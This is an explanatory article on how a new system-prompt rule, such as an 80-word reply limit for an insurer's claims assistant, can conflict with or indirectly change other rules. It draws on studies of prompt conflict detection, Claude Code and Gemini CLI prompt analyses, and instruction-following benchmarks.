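# Testing a new AI prompt rule for conflicts and side effects, and what the tests cannot rule out

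## Prompt rules, domains and indirect effects

A system prompt is the standing text that an organisation gives a language model, before any user speaks, to set how it should behave. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts, describes them as the main means developers have of turning a general-purpose text generator into a specific tool, such as a bank's help desk or a coding tool. A prompt rule is a single instruction in that text that requires, forbids or limits some behaviour, such as "never give out an account number". Organisations often add a rule for one purpose, but it can also change behaviour that other rules govern, and someone who reads only the new rule is unlikely to notice this.

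Real system prompts are often long and deal mostly with practical matters such as tools. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) gathered 407 prompts from 62 vendors. Outsiders had extracted or reconstructed most of them, so the wording is not certain. Prompts for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. In the full collection, a simple keyword classifier put 58% of the classified words under tools and protocols, 12.4% under formatting and style, 5.4% under safety policy and 2.1% under legal matters. These shares are rough, since the classifier was right on only 35 of 48 test passages. Prompts also keep changing. Over 12 dated releases of the prompt Anthropic publishes for its Claude Sonnet models, each update added or removed 1,319 words on average.

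A long prompt usually has several authors. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) recommends keeping prompts outside the program code so that policy teams, subject experts and content reviewers can edit them without a programmer. The rules then form domains, which are groups of rules that serve one purpose, such as privacy or tone, and often have one owner. *Arbiter* (2026) connects this with Conway's Law, an observation from 1968 that a system's structure copies the structure of the organisation that built it. On that reading, contradictions in a long prompt suggest that separate teams wrote its parts and never tested them together. This is only an inference from the text, though a plausible one.

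Other firms may also add text to the prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, uses "operator" for a company or individual that builds on the model and usually gives it instructions through the system prompt. The model's developer may have put its own instructions before the operator's. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out that most parties see only the instructions they added, and that in some supply chains no one is well placed to know the full set. They warn of side effects that nobody has accounted for, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) gives a similar warning about interacting layers of instructions.

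### The claims assistant

In this fictional example, an insurer's assistant answers customers' questions about claims in a chat window. Its system prompt contains 40 rules in five domains.

| Domain | Owner | One of its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Data protection office | Confirm the customer's identity before discussing a claim |
| Tone and length | Customer-experience team | Write in plain, friendly English |
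| Legal disclosures | Legal department | When declining a claim, include the full appeals notice |
| Escalation of distressed customers | Customer-care team | Offer a transfer to a human adviser |
| Use of tools | Engineering | Look up the claim record before stating its status |

Customers on phones have complained about scrolling, so the customer-experience team wants to add a 41st rule: "Keep every reply under 80 words." Anthropic added a length limit to the prompt of its coding tool Claude Code in April 2026, and side effects were discovered after release.

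### Four effects of one rule

Suppose the appeals notice runs to 110 words. Whenever the assistant declines a claim, no single reply can carry the whole notice and stay under 80. This is a direct conflict: in some situation, no reply can obey both rules. In nearly every other conversation the two rules get along, so a tester who never has a claim declined never meets the problem. (The assistant could spread the notice over two replies. Whether that still counts as giving the notice is for a lawyer to settle.)

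Direct conflicts can be harder to spot than a conflict over word count. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for a 2025 model, contains a patient-scheduling prompt that looks consistent at first. One rule forbids booking any appointment without the patient's recorded consent. Another requires the assistant to assign the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. Each rule has a sensible purpose, and a reader has to picture a particular patient to notice the conflict.

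Suppose a customer asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe. Under the old prompt, the assistant takes 130 words to answer yes, unless the house had stood empty for more than 30 days. Under the new prompt, it answers yes in 40 words and omits the exception. No rule forbade the exception, which would have fitted easily within 80 words, but the assistant left it out for brevity. A customer whose house stood empty during six weeks abroad would then wrongly believe that the policy covers the damage. This is an indirect effect, a change in behaviour that the new rule does not mention and its author did not intend. Here it results from a trade-off between brevity and completeness.

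That trade-off could arise in many real prompts. Patsakis and colleagues found language asking for conciseness and language asking for thoroughness in the same file in 286 of their 407 cases. They add that such a pair does not prove a contradiction. For example, one instruction may apply to greetings and the other to research reports.

A new rule can also do harm just by adding to the number of instructions. With 41 instructions to satisfy instead of 40, the assistant might skip the identity check slightly more often, even though word limits have no connection with identity checks. This counts as an effect of load because a 41st rule about date formats might have had the same result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that shorter prompts stating the desired outcome usually work better than process-heavy ones, which is consistent with this worry. However, this is a vendor's rule of thumb,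 and it does not separate the number of rules from their length or wording.

The model may also apply the rule more widely than the customer-experience team intended. The team used "every reply" to mean chat messages to customers, but the assistant also writes a handover note when it transfers a distressed customer to a human adviser, and the rule's wording doesn't clearly exclude that note. If the model applies the 75-word limit there too, the note may describe a water-damaged kitchen but leave out the customer's state of mind.

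OpenAI reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a similar problem when tuning its prompt for GPT-5. The prompt told the model to be thorough when gathering information. Older models had needed this instruction, but GPT-5 gathered context readily without it. On small tasks, the instruction often led GPT-5 to search repeatedly when its own knowledge would have been enough. After Cursor softened the wording, the model made better choices about when to search.

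Askell and Carlsmith discuss an operator's rule whose scope is unclear as written. The rule calls for replies "only in formal English", and a customer writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and forgotten about other languages, or may have wanted English regardless of the customer's language. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider what the operator most plausibly meant and, if the prompt offers no clue, perhaps to reply formally in both languages. That seems reasonable, but an operator still can't tell from the rule's wording which reply a customer will get.

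The skipped identity check and the shortened handover note are also indirect effects, since nobody intended to change either. Distinguishing the routes is useful because they require different evidence. A careful reader who has the appeals notice can find the direct conflict from the text alone, but finding the missing caveat requires checking what actual replies leave out. A load effect could appear in any of the five domains. A test of customer chats would not cover the handover note, which is in a different channel. One incident can also have two causes. For example, a note that omits the customer's distress involves both an overly broad reading and a trade-off for space.

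### Why the model gives no error

Ordinary software can often reject a contradictory configuration. A language model has no such check built in and produces a reply regardless.

The model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and any tool results as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence is called its context. At each of many layers, the model updates its numerical representation of a token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens, an operation called attention. Each token of the reply can therefore draw on every rule in the prompt, whichever section it is in. In the standard design, the weights add up to one, so any added text takes some share of them, though the share may be too small to matter.

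*Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) applies this point to prompts assembled from separate modules, calling a heading "a writing convention, not a namespace boundary". In programming, a namespace keeps the names in one part of a program from colliding with those in another. Models have learnt from their training text that headings group things, so a heading may well influence how a model applies the rules beneath it, but it doesn't guarantee that they stay separate from the rest of the prompt. The insurer can put "Privacy" above one block and "Tone and length" above another, and both blocks still bear on every reply.

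Leakage between domains is possible because a prompt has no formal boundary between its sections. Lin and Liu note that the missing boundary only removes the formal reason to assume that sections behave independently. They say that whether a given prompt actually leaks has to be tested by experiment, as they did with a job-evaluation agent.

When rules conflict, the reply may show little sign of it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 uses reasoning tokens, the text it generates before its answer, to look for a way to reconcile contradictory instructions, where other models might pick one at random. The customer may get a fluent answer in either case. Lin and Liu expect interference between modules to cause subtle unreliability, in which scores or wording drift while the final decisions stay the same. A quality check of decisions alone would miss this drift.

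Model developers rank instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which each instruction has an authority level and the higher level prevails. This helps when a customer demands something the insurer forbids, but much less when the legal department and the customer-experience team disagree, because both write into the same prompt with the same authority.

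The ranking also means that other rules apply besides the insurer's 40. If the assistant runs on Claude, Askell and Carlsmith want it by default to refer users to emergency services, or give basic safety information, whenever there is a risk to human life, regardless of the operator's instructions. A reply to a suicidal claimant would have to include that material and whatever the customer-care team requires, and the team that proposed 80 words probably allowed for neither.

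### Impact analysis and its two questions

Software engineers faced this kind of problem long before language models. They use the term "impact analysis" for working out, before releasing a change, what else it may affect. Etezadi, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, apply it to requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. They call the requirements that a change may affect, directly or indirectly, its impact set.

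One example comes from a satellite data-link system. An engineer proposes to replace or extend SNMP, an older protocol for managing networks, with newer technology. The impact set includes two requirements that use SNMP for the system's internal operations and one about network management functions. It excludes another that discusses SNMP, because its purpose is to let the system work with other systems. A search for "SNMP" would have wrongly included that requirement. Word searches can also easily miss affected requirements, since a requirement about user consent can affect one about access to profile data even when the two share no wording.

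Etezadi and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to find such links. On an industrial document not used in its development, the tool found 85.7% of the affected requirements on average, and the engineer had to inspect only 3.0% of all the requirements. With background knowledge about the field, it found 95.8%. These are good results for a labour-saving tool, but it still missed about one affected requirement in seven, or one in 24 with the background knowledge, and in regulated industries a single miss can be serious.

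A requirement usually joins the impact set because somebody may need to revise it. But a new prompt rule can change how the claims assistant behaves under the 40 old rules even if none of their text needs revising. The insurer therefore needs an impact set made up of behaviours, such as identity checks, caveats and handover notes.

Before release, the insurer needs to find out whether the new rule matches a known interaction pattern and whether anything else changes. An interaction pattern is a recurring, documented way in which rules interfere with each other, such as a length limit conflicting with a mandatory text. Someone can check for known patterns by comparing the prompt with a list, but finding other changes requires observing what the assistant does.

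A match gives the insurer something specific to test or reword. A rule with no match could still cause problems, because the list includes only what people have already noticed and written down. Matching may also miss load effects, which don't depend on any particular pair of rules. A rule's effect also depends on the model. Cursor's thoroughness rule worked with older models, but the same wording backfired with GPT-5, so a check of the text alone would have given the same result for both.

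Length rules can also affect different models differently. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the GPT-6.2 Astra model writes more concisely by default than earlier models, and developers who switch to it should revisit instructions like "be concise". An 80-word limit that trims padding from one model's replies could remove useful content from another's.

Suppose the insurer does check for patterns, finds the clash with the appeals notice and exempts legal notices from the limit. It checks again and finds no match, but the reply about the burst pipe still leaves out the 30 days.

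## Reading the prompt for known conflict patterns

The insurer can run this kind of check on the prompt's text alone, before the assistant answers any customers. Tony Mason published a procedure for it, *Arbiter*, in March 2026 and corrected the paper in October. He tried it on the system prompts of three coding agents (assistants that write code, edit files and run commands): Anthropic's Claude Code (1,490 lines), OpenAI's Codex CLI (298 lines) and Google's Gemini CLI (245 lines).

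### Blocks, labels and rules

Mason first divided the prompt of Claude Code, version 2.1.50, into 56 continuous passages, or blocks, and gave each block four labels. The tier shows whether the block applies to the whole system, a domain or an application. The category is its subject, such as security or workflow. The modality shows whether it is a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or plain information. The scope is the set of topics or tools it governs. In the insurer's prompt, "Look up the claim record before stating its status" would be a mandate about tool use, and its scope would be claim records and status updates.

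Five rules then define what counts as interference between blocks:

- Mandate–prohibition conflict: one block requires what another forbids.
- Scope overlap redundancy: two blocks govern the same thing in different words.
- Priority marker ambiguity: the markers of importance leave it unclear which block comes first.
- Implicit dependency: one block relies on something that another controls, and neither mentions it.
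- Verbatim duplication: the same text appears twice.

Ordinary code can find duplicated text and priority markers. For redundant overlaps and implicit dependencies, a language model reads the two blocks and answers a question written for that rule. Mandate–prohibition conflicts require both methods.

Comparing 56 blocks with 56 blocks under five rules makes 15,680 checks. This counts each pair twice and includes each block against itself. The 1,540 distinct pairs would need 7,700 checks. Mason filtered out pairs that share no scope or have the wrong modalities. For example, two pieces of guidance can't form a mandate–prohibition conflict. That left 100 to 200 pairs to examine.

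The filter can miss a conflict if the labels don't show that two rules overlap. If someone labels the appeals notice "declined claims" and the word limit "style", the two share no scope and nobody compares them. *Policy Central* (Baker, Kuo and Pollas, 2026) describes a similar problem in a system that looks for conflicts in a US police department's written policies. One policy says that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty, and another says that officers must wear uniform on extra-duty jobs. When a search ranked passages by similarity, neither rule was among the 20 passages most similar to the other, so the model that judges conflicts would never have received the pair.

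### What the rules found in Claude Code

Mason lists 21 interference patterns in the Claude Code prompt. Four are direct contradictions, all about TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to keep a task list. Two general passages require the tool, with wording such as "ALWAYS use", while the instructions for committing code (saving a set of changes) and for opening a pull request (asking others to merge the changes) forbid it. Pairing each general passage with each prohibition gives four contradictions, but they are all the same disagreement. An agent that is committing code still has to break one of the instructions.

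A human reader would probably treat the commit instructions as an exception to the general rule. Baker and colleagues told their judging model to accept that reading only where the narrower passage is explicitly worded as an exception. By that standard, adding a phrase such as "except when committing code" to the general passage would remove the contradiction.

Thirteen of the patterns are overlaps. The rule that the agent must read a file before editing it appears in three places, in slightly different wording. The three versions agree today, but someone could later edit one and forget the others. Two overlaps look a lot like the insurer's problem. A general demand for conciseness is in tension with the extra output that task lists create and with the web-search tool's requirements about sources.

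There are two priority ambiguities. The first is that one part of the prompt encourages the agent to make several tool calls at once, while the commit instructions prescribe a specific order. The second is that the security policy appears twice, word for word. The last two patterns are implicit dependencies. In the clearer one, plan mode forbids the agent to use its file-editing tools, and another rule forbids it to handle files through the command line. The prompt contains no mention that these rules together block both methods.

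Mason rates four of the 21 as critical, three as major and 14 as minor. He also reports that a program could detect 20 of them without a language model. But such a program would depend on labels that Mason assigned by hand, and the paper is inconsistent about the one exception, which is plan mode in the main text but the conflict between conciseness and task lists in the full list.

### Reading without a checklist

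A rule can only find the kind of problem it describes. To look for others, Mason gave each prompt to a series of language models with a deliberately vague request to read it and note anything interesting. Each model graded its findings from "curious" to "alarming" and listed what it had not explored. The next model received all of this and was told not to repeat it. Each model also voted on whether another reading would be worthwhile.

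This produced 152 findings: 116 for Claude Code, 15 for Codex CLI and 21 for Gemini CLI. The readings cost 27 cents, not counting one that Mason ran on a subscription.

One finding in Gemini CLI matches the 80-word problem well. A rule called "Explain Before Acting" requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call. Another limits output to fewer than three lines and bans "mechanical tool-use narration". Mason says no reply can satisfy both once a task needs several tool calls. A sentence before every call is almost exactly what the second rule bans, though its line limit might leave room for a couple of short explanations.

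Another finding concerns how two parts of the Gemini CLI prompt interact. A tool saves the user's preferences. When the conversation grows too long, the model follows separate instructions to summarise it in a fixed form. That summary becomes the agent's only memory, and the form has no field for saved preferences. Mason concludes that the preferences must disappear, but they would survive if the program stored them elsewhere and loaded them again, which the prompt's text might not reveal. He cites a Google bug report as independent confirmation, but that report was about the summarising step getting stuck in a loop, and Google's fix did not change the form. Google therefore confirmed a fault in the summarising step, but whether users lost their preferences remains untested.

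Ten successive readings of Claude Code turned up 21, 9, 14, 12, 10, 5, 20, 3, 14 and 8 new findings. Someone watching those counts might have stopped after the sixth reading, just before the seventh turned up 20. Mason's rule was to stop when three models in a row voted against another reading, which happened at readings eight to ten. Those votes are hard to interpret because the last two models had just added 14 and 8 findings. If Mason had stopped at the first "no", he would have missed 22 of the 116 findings.

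For the other two prompts, Mason stopped at the first "no", after two readings of Codex CLI and three of Gemini CLI. The original paper said that the three-vote rule had worked for all three prompts. He corrected this and two other statements about his method in October, after an outside review and his own audit of the stored data.

The second correction concerns how the findings were checked. The original paper said that a person had reviewed all the findings from the open reading and that different models had confirmed each other's. Mason had read the findings while sorting them into types, but he did not record whether each one was correct, so he can't give the precision, or the share of the 152 that are correct. The models could not have confirmed each other's findings, because each was instructed not to repeat what earlier ones had found.

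Mason also withdrew the claim that different models find different kinds of problem, and now calls it a hypothesis. The instruction not to repeat problems would lead any series of readers to report different ones, even if the readers were the same model run ten times. He never ran that comparison, although he estimates it would cost less than a dollar.

Mason labelled the 21 patterns by hand, and they serve as both the reported result and the ground truth, meaning the correct answers for scoring the method. No one else labelled the prompt independently, and the five rules grew out of his first analysis of the same text. So we can't use the 21 patterns to measure how many problems the method misses or how many false alarms it raises. They are still useful as examples, because anyone can look up the two passages in each one and judge.

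Other work suggests that the missing precision figure could be low. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested how well language models find contradictions in companies' privacy policies. Between 9.1% and 26.3% of the contradictions they reported were genuine, depending on the setup. Those percentages don't carry over here, because privacy policies are a different sort of text and many of Mason's findings are observations rather than claimed contradictions. But they are a good reason for a person to check each finding before anyone rewrites a rule because of it.

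### How well models spot a conflict

Much of this procedure relies on a language model to recognise conflicts. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *ConInstruct*. They started from 100 user requests, for things like emails and travel plans, each with constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. From these they made 864 requests, each with one added constraint that contradicted an existing one, such as "at least 10 sentences" in a request for exactly five. They then asked 18 models whether each request contained a conflict.

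They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of real conflicts that a model catches. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 87.3%. Because each test set held roughly as many clean requests as conflicting ones, a model that always answered "conflict" would score about 67%. One of the Gemini 1.5 models scored 67.1%, so reading the request hardly helped it. A model can also score high despite many false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 88.5% on several types of conflict, and a model would get that score if it caught all 100 conflicts but wrongly flagged 26 of 100 clean requests.

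Most of the models did better when the conflicting constraints were of the same type. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 92.7% on same-type conflicts and 74.6% on conflicts between types, such as a required phrase that breaks a rule about tone. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet had almost no gap, averaging 87.7% and 86.3%.

These results probably understate how well current models handle such plain conflicts. The test used Claude 4.5 Sonnet from September 2025, DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 and GPT-4o from November 2024. But the task was easier than reading a real system prompt. The requests averaged 139 words, and the annotators rewrote any conflict they found ambiguous. One example they give of an ambiguous conflict is a limit of 150–200 words alongside a demand that the email be "brief", and real prompts contain many such pairs. None of the nine conflict types sets a length limit against required content,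 as in the insurer's case. He and colleagues leave implicit conflicts to future work. Those take several steps of reasoning or some common sense to see.

Unless told to look for conflicts, the models seldom mentioned them. Given a request with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without pointing them out in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it pointed out the problem in only 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36%, and in 9% it made the choice itself and said so. When GPT-4o was instructed to look for conflicts, it asked the user about 96% of the conflicting requests, but also questioned 40% of the requests without conflicts.

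Some of the models in *ConInstruct* both detected and resolved conflicts, so Mason's argument that the same agent can't do both is too strong. Screening the prompt as a separate task still makes sense, because a claims assistant that stops to ask about its own rules would be asking a customer who can't see or change the prompt.

Detection rates are lower on real organisational rules. Baker and colleagues built a test set of 302 pairs of police policy sections, 26 of them in conflict. Their more thorough system recognised 88.5% of the conflicts when it was given the right pair, but 61.5% when it had to find the pair among all the sections and requirements of the documents. Some of that loss came from how much the model had to read at once. In an earlier version, cutting the list from about 6,000 requirements per call to about 1,500 raised the number of conflicts found from 12 to 17.

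The system also raised many false alarms. With the pairs supplied, it flagged 57 conflicts, but only 23 were real, a precision of 40.4%. Baker and colleagues calculate that precision would fall to about 6% if conflicts were ten times rarer, as they may well be in ordinary policy documents. All these numbers are rough. The test had only 26 conflicts, so the 88.5% recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 96%. Models produced most of the labels, and people checked only the disputed ones. The researchers also tuned the system on the same pairs they used to test it.

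A more powerful model does not necessarily catch more conflicts. When the team replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger Opus 4.8 for the final judgement, the share of conflicts caught fell from 88.5% to 42.3%. The team had written the instructions for Sonnet 4.5, which may explain part of the drop. An organisation that changes its screening model should therefore retest the screen on known conflicts. Baker and colleagues tell police departments that a report finding no conflicts is not evidence that their policies have none.

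### A table of known patterns

Keyword searches take even less effort and find a lot. Besides the prompts that ask for both brevity and thoroughness, Patsakis and colleagues found 116 that both ban lists and require lists, tables or similar formatting. Another 85 contain language both for and against asking the user clarifying questions. They also tried PromptLint, a program that checks prompts against fixed rules. It flagged overlong sentences in 95% of the files, which gives a reviewer little help in deciding what to read first. Its check for passwords and other secrets flagged four files, none of which contained any. Searches like these can suggest where to look, but someone still has to read the two passages together.

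The obvious fix for a priority ambiguity is to state which rule wins. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such rankings. The researchers put conflicting instructions into a single message and gave each an explicit priority, using up to 12 levels. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the 853 tasks correctly. On coding tasks, accuracy was 7 to 24 percentage points lower with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts than with six levels and no conflicts, although the number of instructions to obey was the same.

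A task failed if the model missed even one instruction, and many tasks had a dozen or more. Following a single exception for legal notices should be far easier, so the result is a better argument against ranking all 41 rules than against one clear exception.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) distinguishes hard conflicts, which are contradictions, from soft conflicts, where a model has difficulty following two instructions together. It estimates how strongly two instructions conflict by giving both to a model and checking whether the response follows them. It also describes three instructions that are harder to follow together than any two of them, so comparing rules only in pairs can underestimate the difficulty.

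The table below brings these patterns together with those from the insurer's example. Where it names no source, the instance comes from *Arbiter*.

| Pattern | How to recognise it | Documented instance | Visible in the text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | One rule requires an action that another forbids in the same situation | Claude Code's task list during commits | Yes |
| Limit against required content | A cap on length, and required text or steps that may exceed it | Gemini CLI's explanations and minimal output | Yes, if the reader has the required text and works through a case |
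| Brevity against completeness | A general demand for short output, and a duty that takes words | Claude Code's conciseness and web-search sources | The tension is, but not what the model will leave out |
| Duplicate rules | The same requirement in several places, with different wording | Claude Code's rule on reading a file before editing it | Yes |
| Unclear priority | Two rules apply and neither gives way | Claude Code's parallel calls and commit order | The gap is, but not which rule the model will follow |
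| Act or ask | "Finish the task" beside "check with the user first" | All three coding agents; 85 prompts with related wording in Patsakis and colleagues | The tension is, but not where the model will draw the line |
| Blocked route | One rule removes the means of doing something, and another removes the alternative | Claude Code's plan mode | Usually, if the reader traces the steps of a task |
| Lost information | One part of the system saves something that another part has no place for | Gemini CLI's saved preferences | Only partly, since the program may keep a copy elsewhere |
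| Overbroad scope | "Every", "always" or "never" without a stated channel or task | Cursor's thoroughness rule, as OpenAI described it | The wording is, but not how the model will read it |
| Three or more rules | Any two fit together, but the whole set does not | The three instructions in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* | Rarely, if the reader compares only pairs |
| Load | No particular wording; the prompt simply has more rules | Lower compliance as instructions increase, in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* | No |

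### Screening the 80-word rule

Before comparing anything, the insurer needs to collect all the text that the assistant will receive, including tool descriptions, which may sit outside the prompt. Anthropic, for example, moved many of Claude Code's tool definitions out of the prompt text between versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71. The insurer also needs any documents that the rules refer to, such as the appeals notice. The completed screen should remain valid until the prompt changes. When Mason recorded 49 Claude Code sessions in March 2026, the only differences within a version were details such as the date and the working folder.

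The new rule is a limit that applies to every reply. Nearly all the existing rules affect replies in some way, so filtering by scope would remove very few of them. The insurer may as well compare the new rule with all 40.

Baker and colleagues' system wrongly flagged 34 of the 276 pairs that were not in conflict, or about one in eight. At that rate, comparing a new rule with the other 40 would produce about five false alarms, which a person could deal with in an afternoon. Comparing all 41 rules with each other would take 820 comparisons and might produce about a hundred false alarms. The rate for the insurer's prompt could be quite different, but it makes sense to screen each new rule as it arrives instead of waiting to review them all at once.

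Suppose the comparison finds that the appeals notice in the legal domain conflicts with the 80-word limit. In the tone and length domain, an old rule already says "Keep answers brief". It agrees with the new rule for now, but the team should merge the two so that nobody later changes only one. Another rule in that domain, to explain insurance terms in plain words, can usually be followed within 80 words, so the reader marks it as a possible conflict between brevity and completeness that needs testing. In the escalation domain, the reader marks the handover note as a question of scope. The identity check and the claim lookup match no pattern.

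Comparing pairs would still miss some conflicts. For example, a distressed customer might open a chat and ask which documents to send. One rule requires a 30-word explanation of why the assistant must confirm the customer's identity, another requires a 45-word fraud warning whenever the assistant asks for documents, and a third requires a 25-word offer of a human adviser. Any two of these texts fit within the limit, but all three total 100 words and exceed it. To find this conflict by brute force, the insurer would have to compare the new rule with all 9,880 sets of three old rules. For a length limit, it is easier to list every text the assistant must include, with its length, and add up those that one situation can trigger together.

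The team then rewrites the rule: "Keep chat messages to customers under 80 words, not counting legal notices." This resolves the conflict with the appeals notice and does not affect the handover note. It also happens to fix the distressed customer's case, because the fraud warning is a legal notice and the other two texts take only 55 words. The team runs another comparison and finds nothing that would stop the release.

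### What the text leaves open

Contradictory instructions in a prompt may not affect the agent's behavior. Claude Code might follow the ban on task lists nearly every time it commits code, in which case the contradiction would be harmless. Mason examined only the text, so he can't say how often the agent makes mistakes. Removing parts of the same prompt and measuring what changes, known as ablation, gives more direct evidence.

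The wording also doesn't show which rule the model will follow. In a study by He and colleagues, models were more likely to follow whichever of two conflicting constraints came later. If that holds for system prompts, adding the original 80-word rule at the end could have made the model more likely to follow it than the appeals notice. But the study tested three types of conflict in short user requests, so it is weak evidence for predicting what happens in a long system prompt.

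Reading the prompt works least well for problems that don't involve two conflicting rules. The burst-pipe reply left out an exception that no rule requires, so reading the prompt would reveal no conflict with the word limit. An experienced reader might guess that a word limit would make the model drop caveats and add a rule to protect them, but wouldn't know how often this happens or whether the added rule helps.

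Engineers had this problem with telephone features long before language models. Two features could work separately but interfere when a customer had both. Formal checking can prove that certain rules never contradict each other, but only if someone has translated them into logic, and "write in plain, friendly English" doesn't translate well. Formal checking also can't reveal load effects, so the insurer has to find those by running the assistant with and without the 41st rule.

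## Benchmark experiments on adding instructions

Several research groups have run this kind of comparison by giving a language model standard test tasks, adding instructions and measuring what gets worse. The tasks are mostly maths problems, short texts and computer programs, which are very different from insurance claims. But a program can check most of the answers, so the experiments can detect changes that would be hard to see in customer chats.

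### Rules the model already obeyed

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a metric called SustainScore to test whether adding a rule that describes what a model already does interferes with solving tasks. They take problems that the model has solved and turn features of its correct answers into constraints, such as "write at least 18 full sentences". Then they give it the same problems with the constraints attached. The model could solve the problems and meet the constraints by repeating its first answers.

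Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 maths problems. For each of the 80, the researchers add five constraints taken from the model's answer, covering its method, length, style, structure and keywords. If the model now solves 72 of the 80, its SustainScore is 72/80, or 90%. The 20 problems it failed at first don't count, so the score can't show whether the constraints would have helped with any of them. If the model had solved five of them with constraints added, its accuracy on all 100 would have fallen only from 80% to 77%.

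Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on maths, coding and questions that require facts from several documents. For six of these models, the table shows the percentage of problems solved without the constraints that the model still solved with them.

| Model | Maths | Multi-document questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
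| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a school math problem about how many crabs three people own in total. It correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46 and laid out the steps under headings as instructed, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. In a coding task, a constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash added the word to a function name that the task had specified, so its answer failed even though the logic was right. Some of the coding losses may therefore have little to do with reasoning.

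The constraints also account for only part of the measured losses. Every model starts at 100% by construction, so any change to the request can only lower the score. Qi and colleagues tested this by padding the maths problems to the length of the constrained versions without adding any constraints. Six models then scored between 92.6% and 97.9%, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% with the constraints. On average, the loss from rewording was about half of the total loss, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. The remaining 3 to 8 points do seem to come from the constraints.

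Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't in that check, and rewording alone might explain its loss of only 3.3% on maths. The check also covered only maths, while the largest losses were on the other two tasks. The multi-document results are especially doubtful because even the best model got only 45.1% of those questions right at first, some perhaps by luck.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues added a single constraint at a time. Length constraints did the most harm on average, and keyword constraints did almost as much. With a length constraint, the smaller models still solved 77.2% of the problems they had solved without it, compared with 85.0% for a constraint on structure. This is only weak evidence that adding a word limit does harm, since some of the length constraints set a minimum.

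They also raised the number of required keywords in maths problems from 1 to 16. Eight models included the keywords more than 94% of the time on average, but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. A tester who checked only whether the model obeyed the new rule would have missed this loss. Most of it came with the first five keywords, then it levelled off. Because 16 keywords are a poor stand-in for 40 different rules, the levelling off is only weak evidence that adding a 41st rule to a real prompt would do little harm.

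Qi and colleagues suggest that models go wrong because they pay too much attention to the constraints. At each step of a reply, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention. They then calculated a score by dividing the constraints' share of that set by their share of the whole context. In seven models working on maths, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end.

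This is only a correlation. A model that has already made a mistake may attend more to the constraints afterwards, or a hard problem may cause both the mistake and the unusual attention. Part of the late rise may also come from how the score is calculated, because it divides by the constraints' share of the context, which shrinks as the reply grows. To show that attention to the constraints causes the errors, someone would have to reduce it during the reply and check whether the model gets those answers right again.

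### How many rules at once

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) tested much longer lists of instructions in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* In their benchmark, IFScale, models must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified keywords. With 500 keywords, the best of the 20 models reached 68% accuracy.

Those figures are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that improvement from a rerun of the benchmark about a year later. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems, so this is a vendor's claim. It also covers only keywords, which are about the easiest kind of rule to follow.

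Newer models still have trouble following long lists of mixed rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always included: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every reply, and the table gives the percentage that followed every rule.

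| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

More rules mean more chances to fail, so a score like this falls as the list grows even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before. But that explains only part of the decline. If failures are independent, 93.8% perfect replies with ten rules means that Claude Sonnet 5 followed each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its replies should have been perfect with 40 rules, but only 23.8% were. The added rules were also easier on average than the original five, which makes the drop more surprising.

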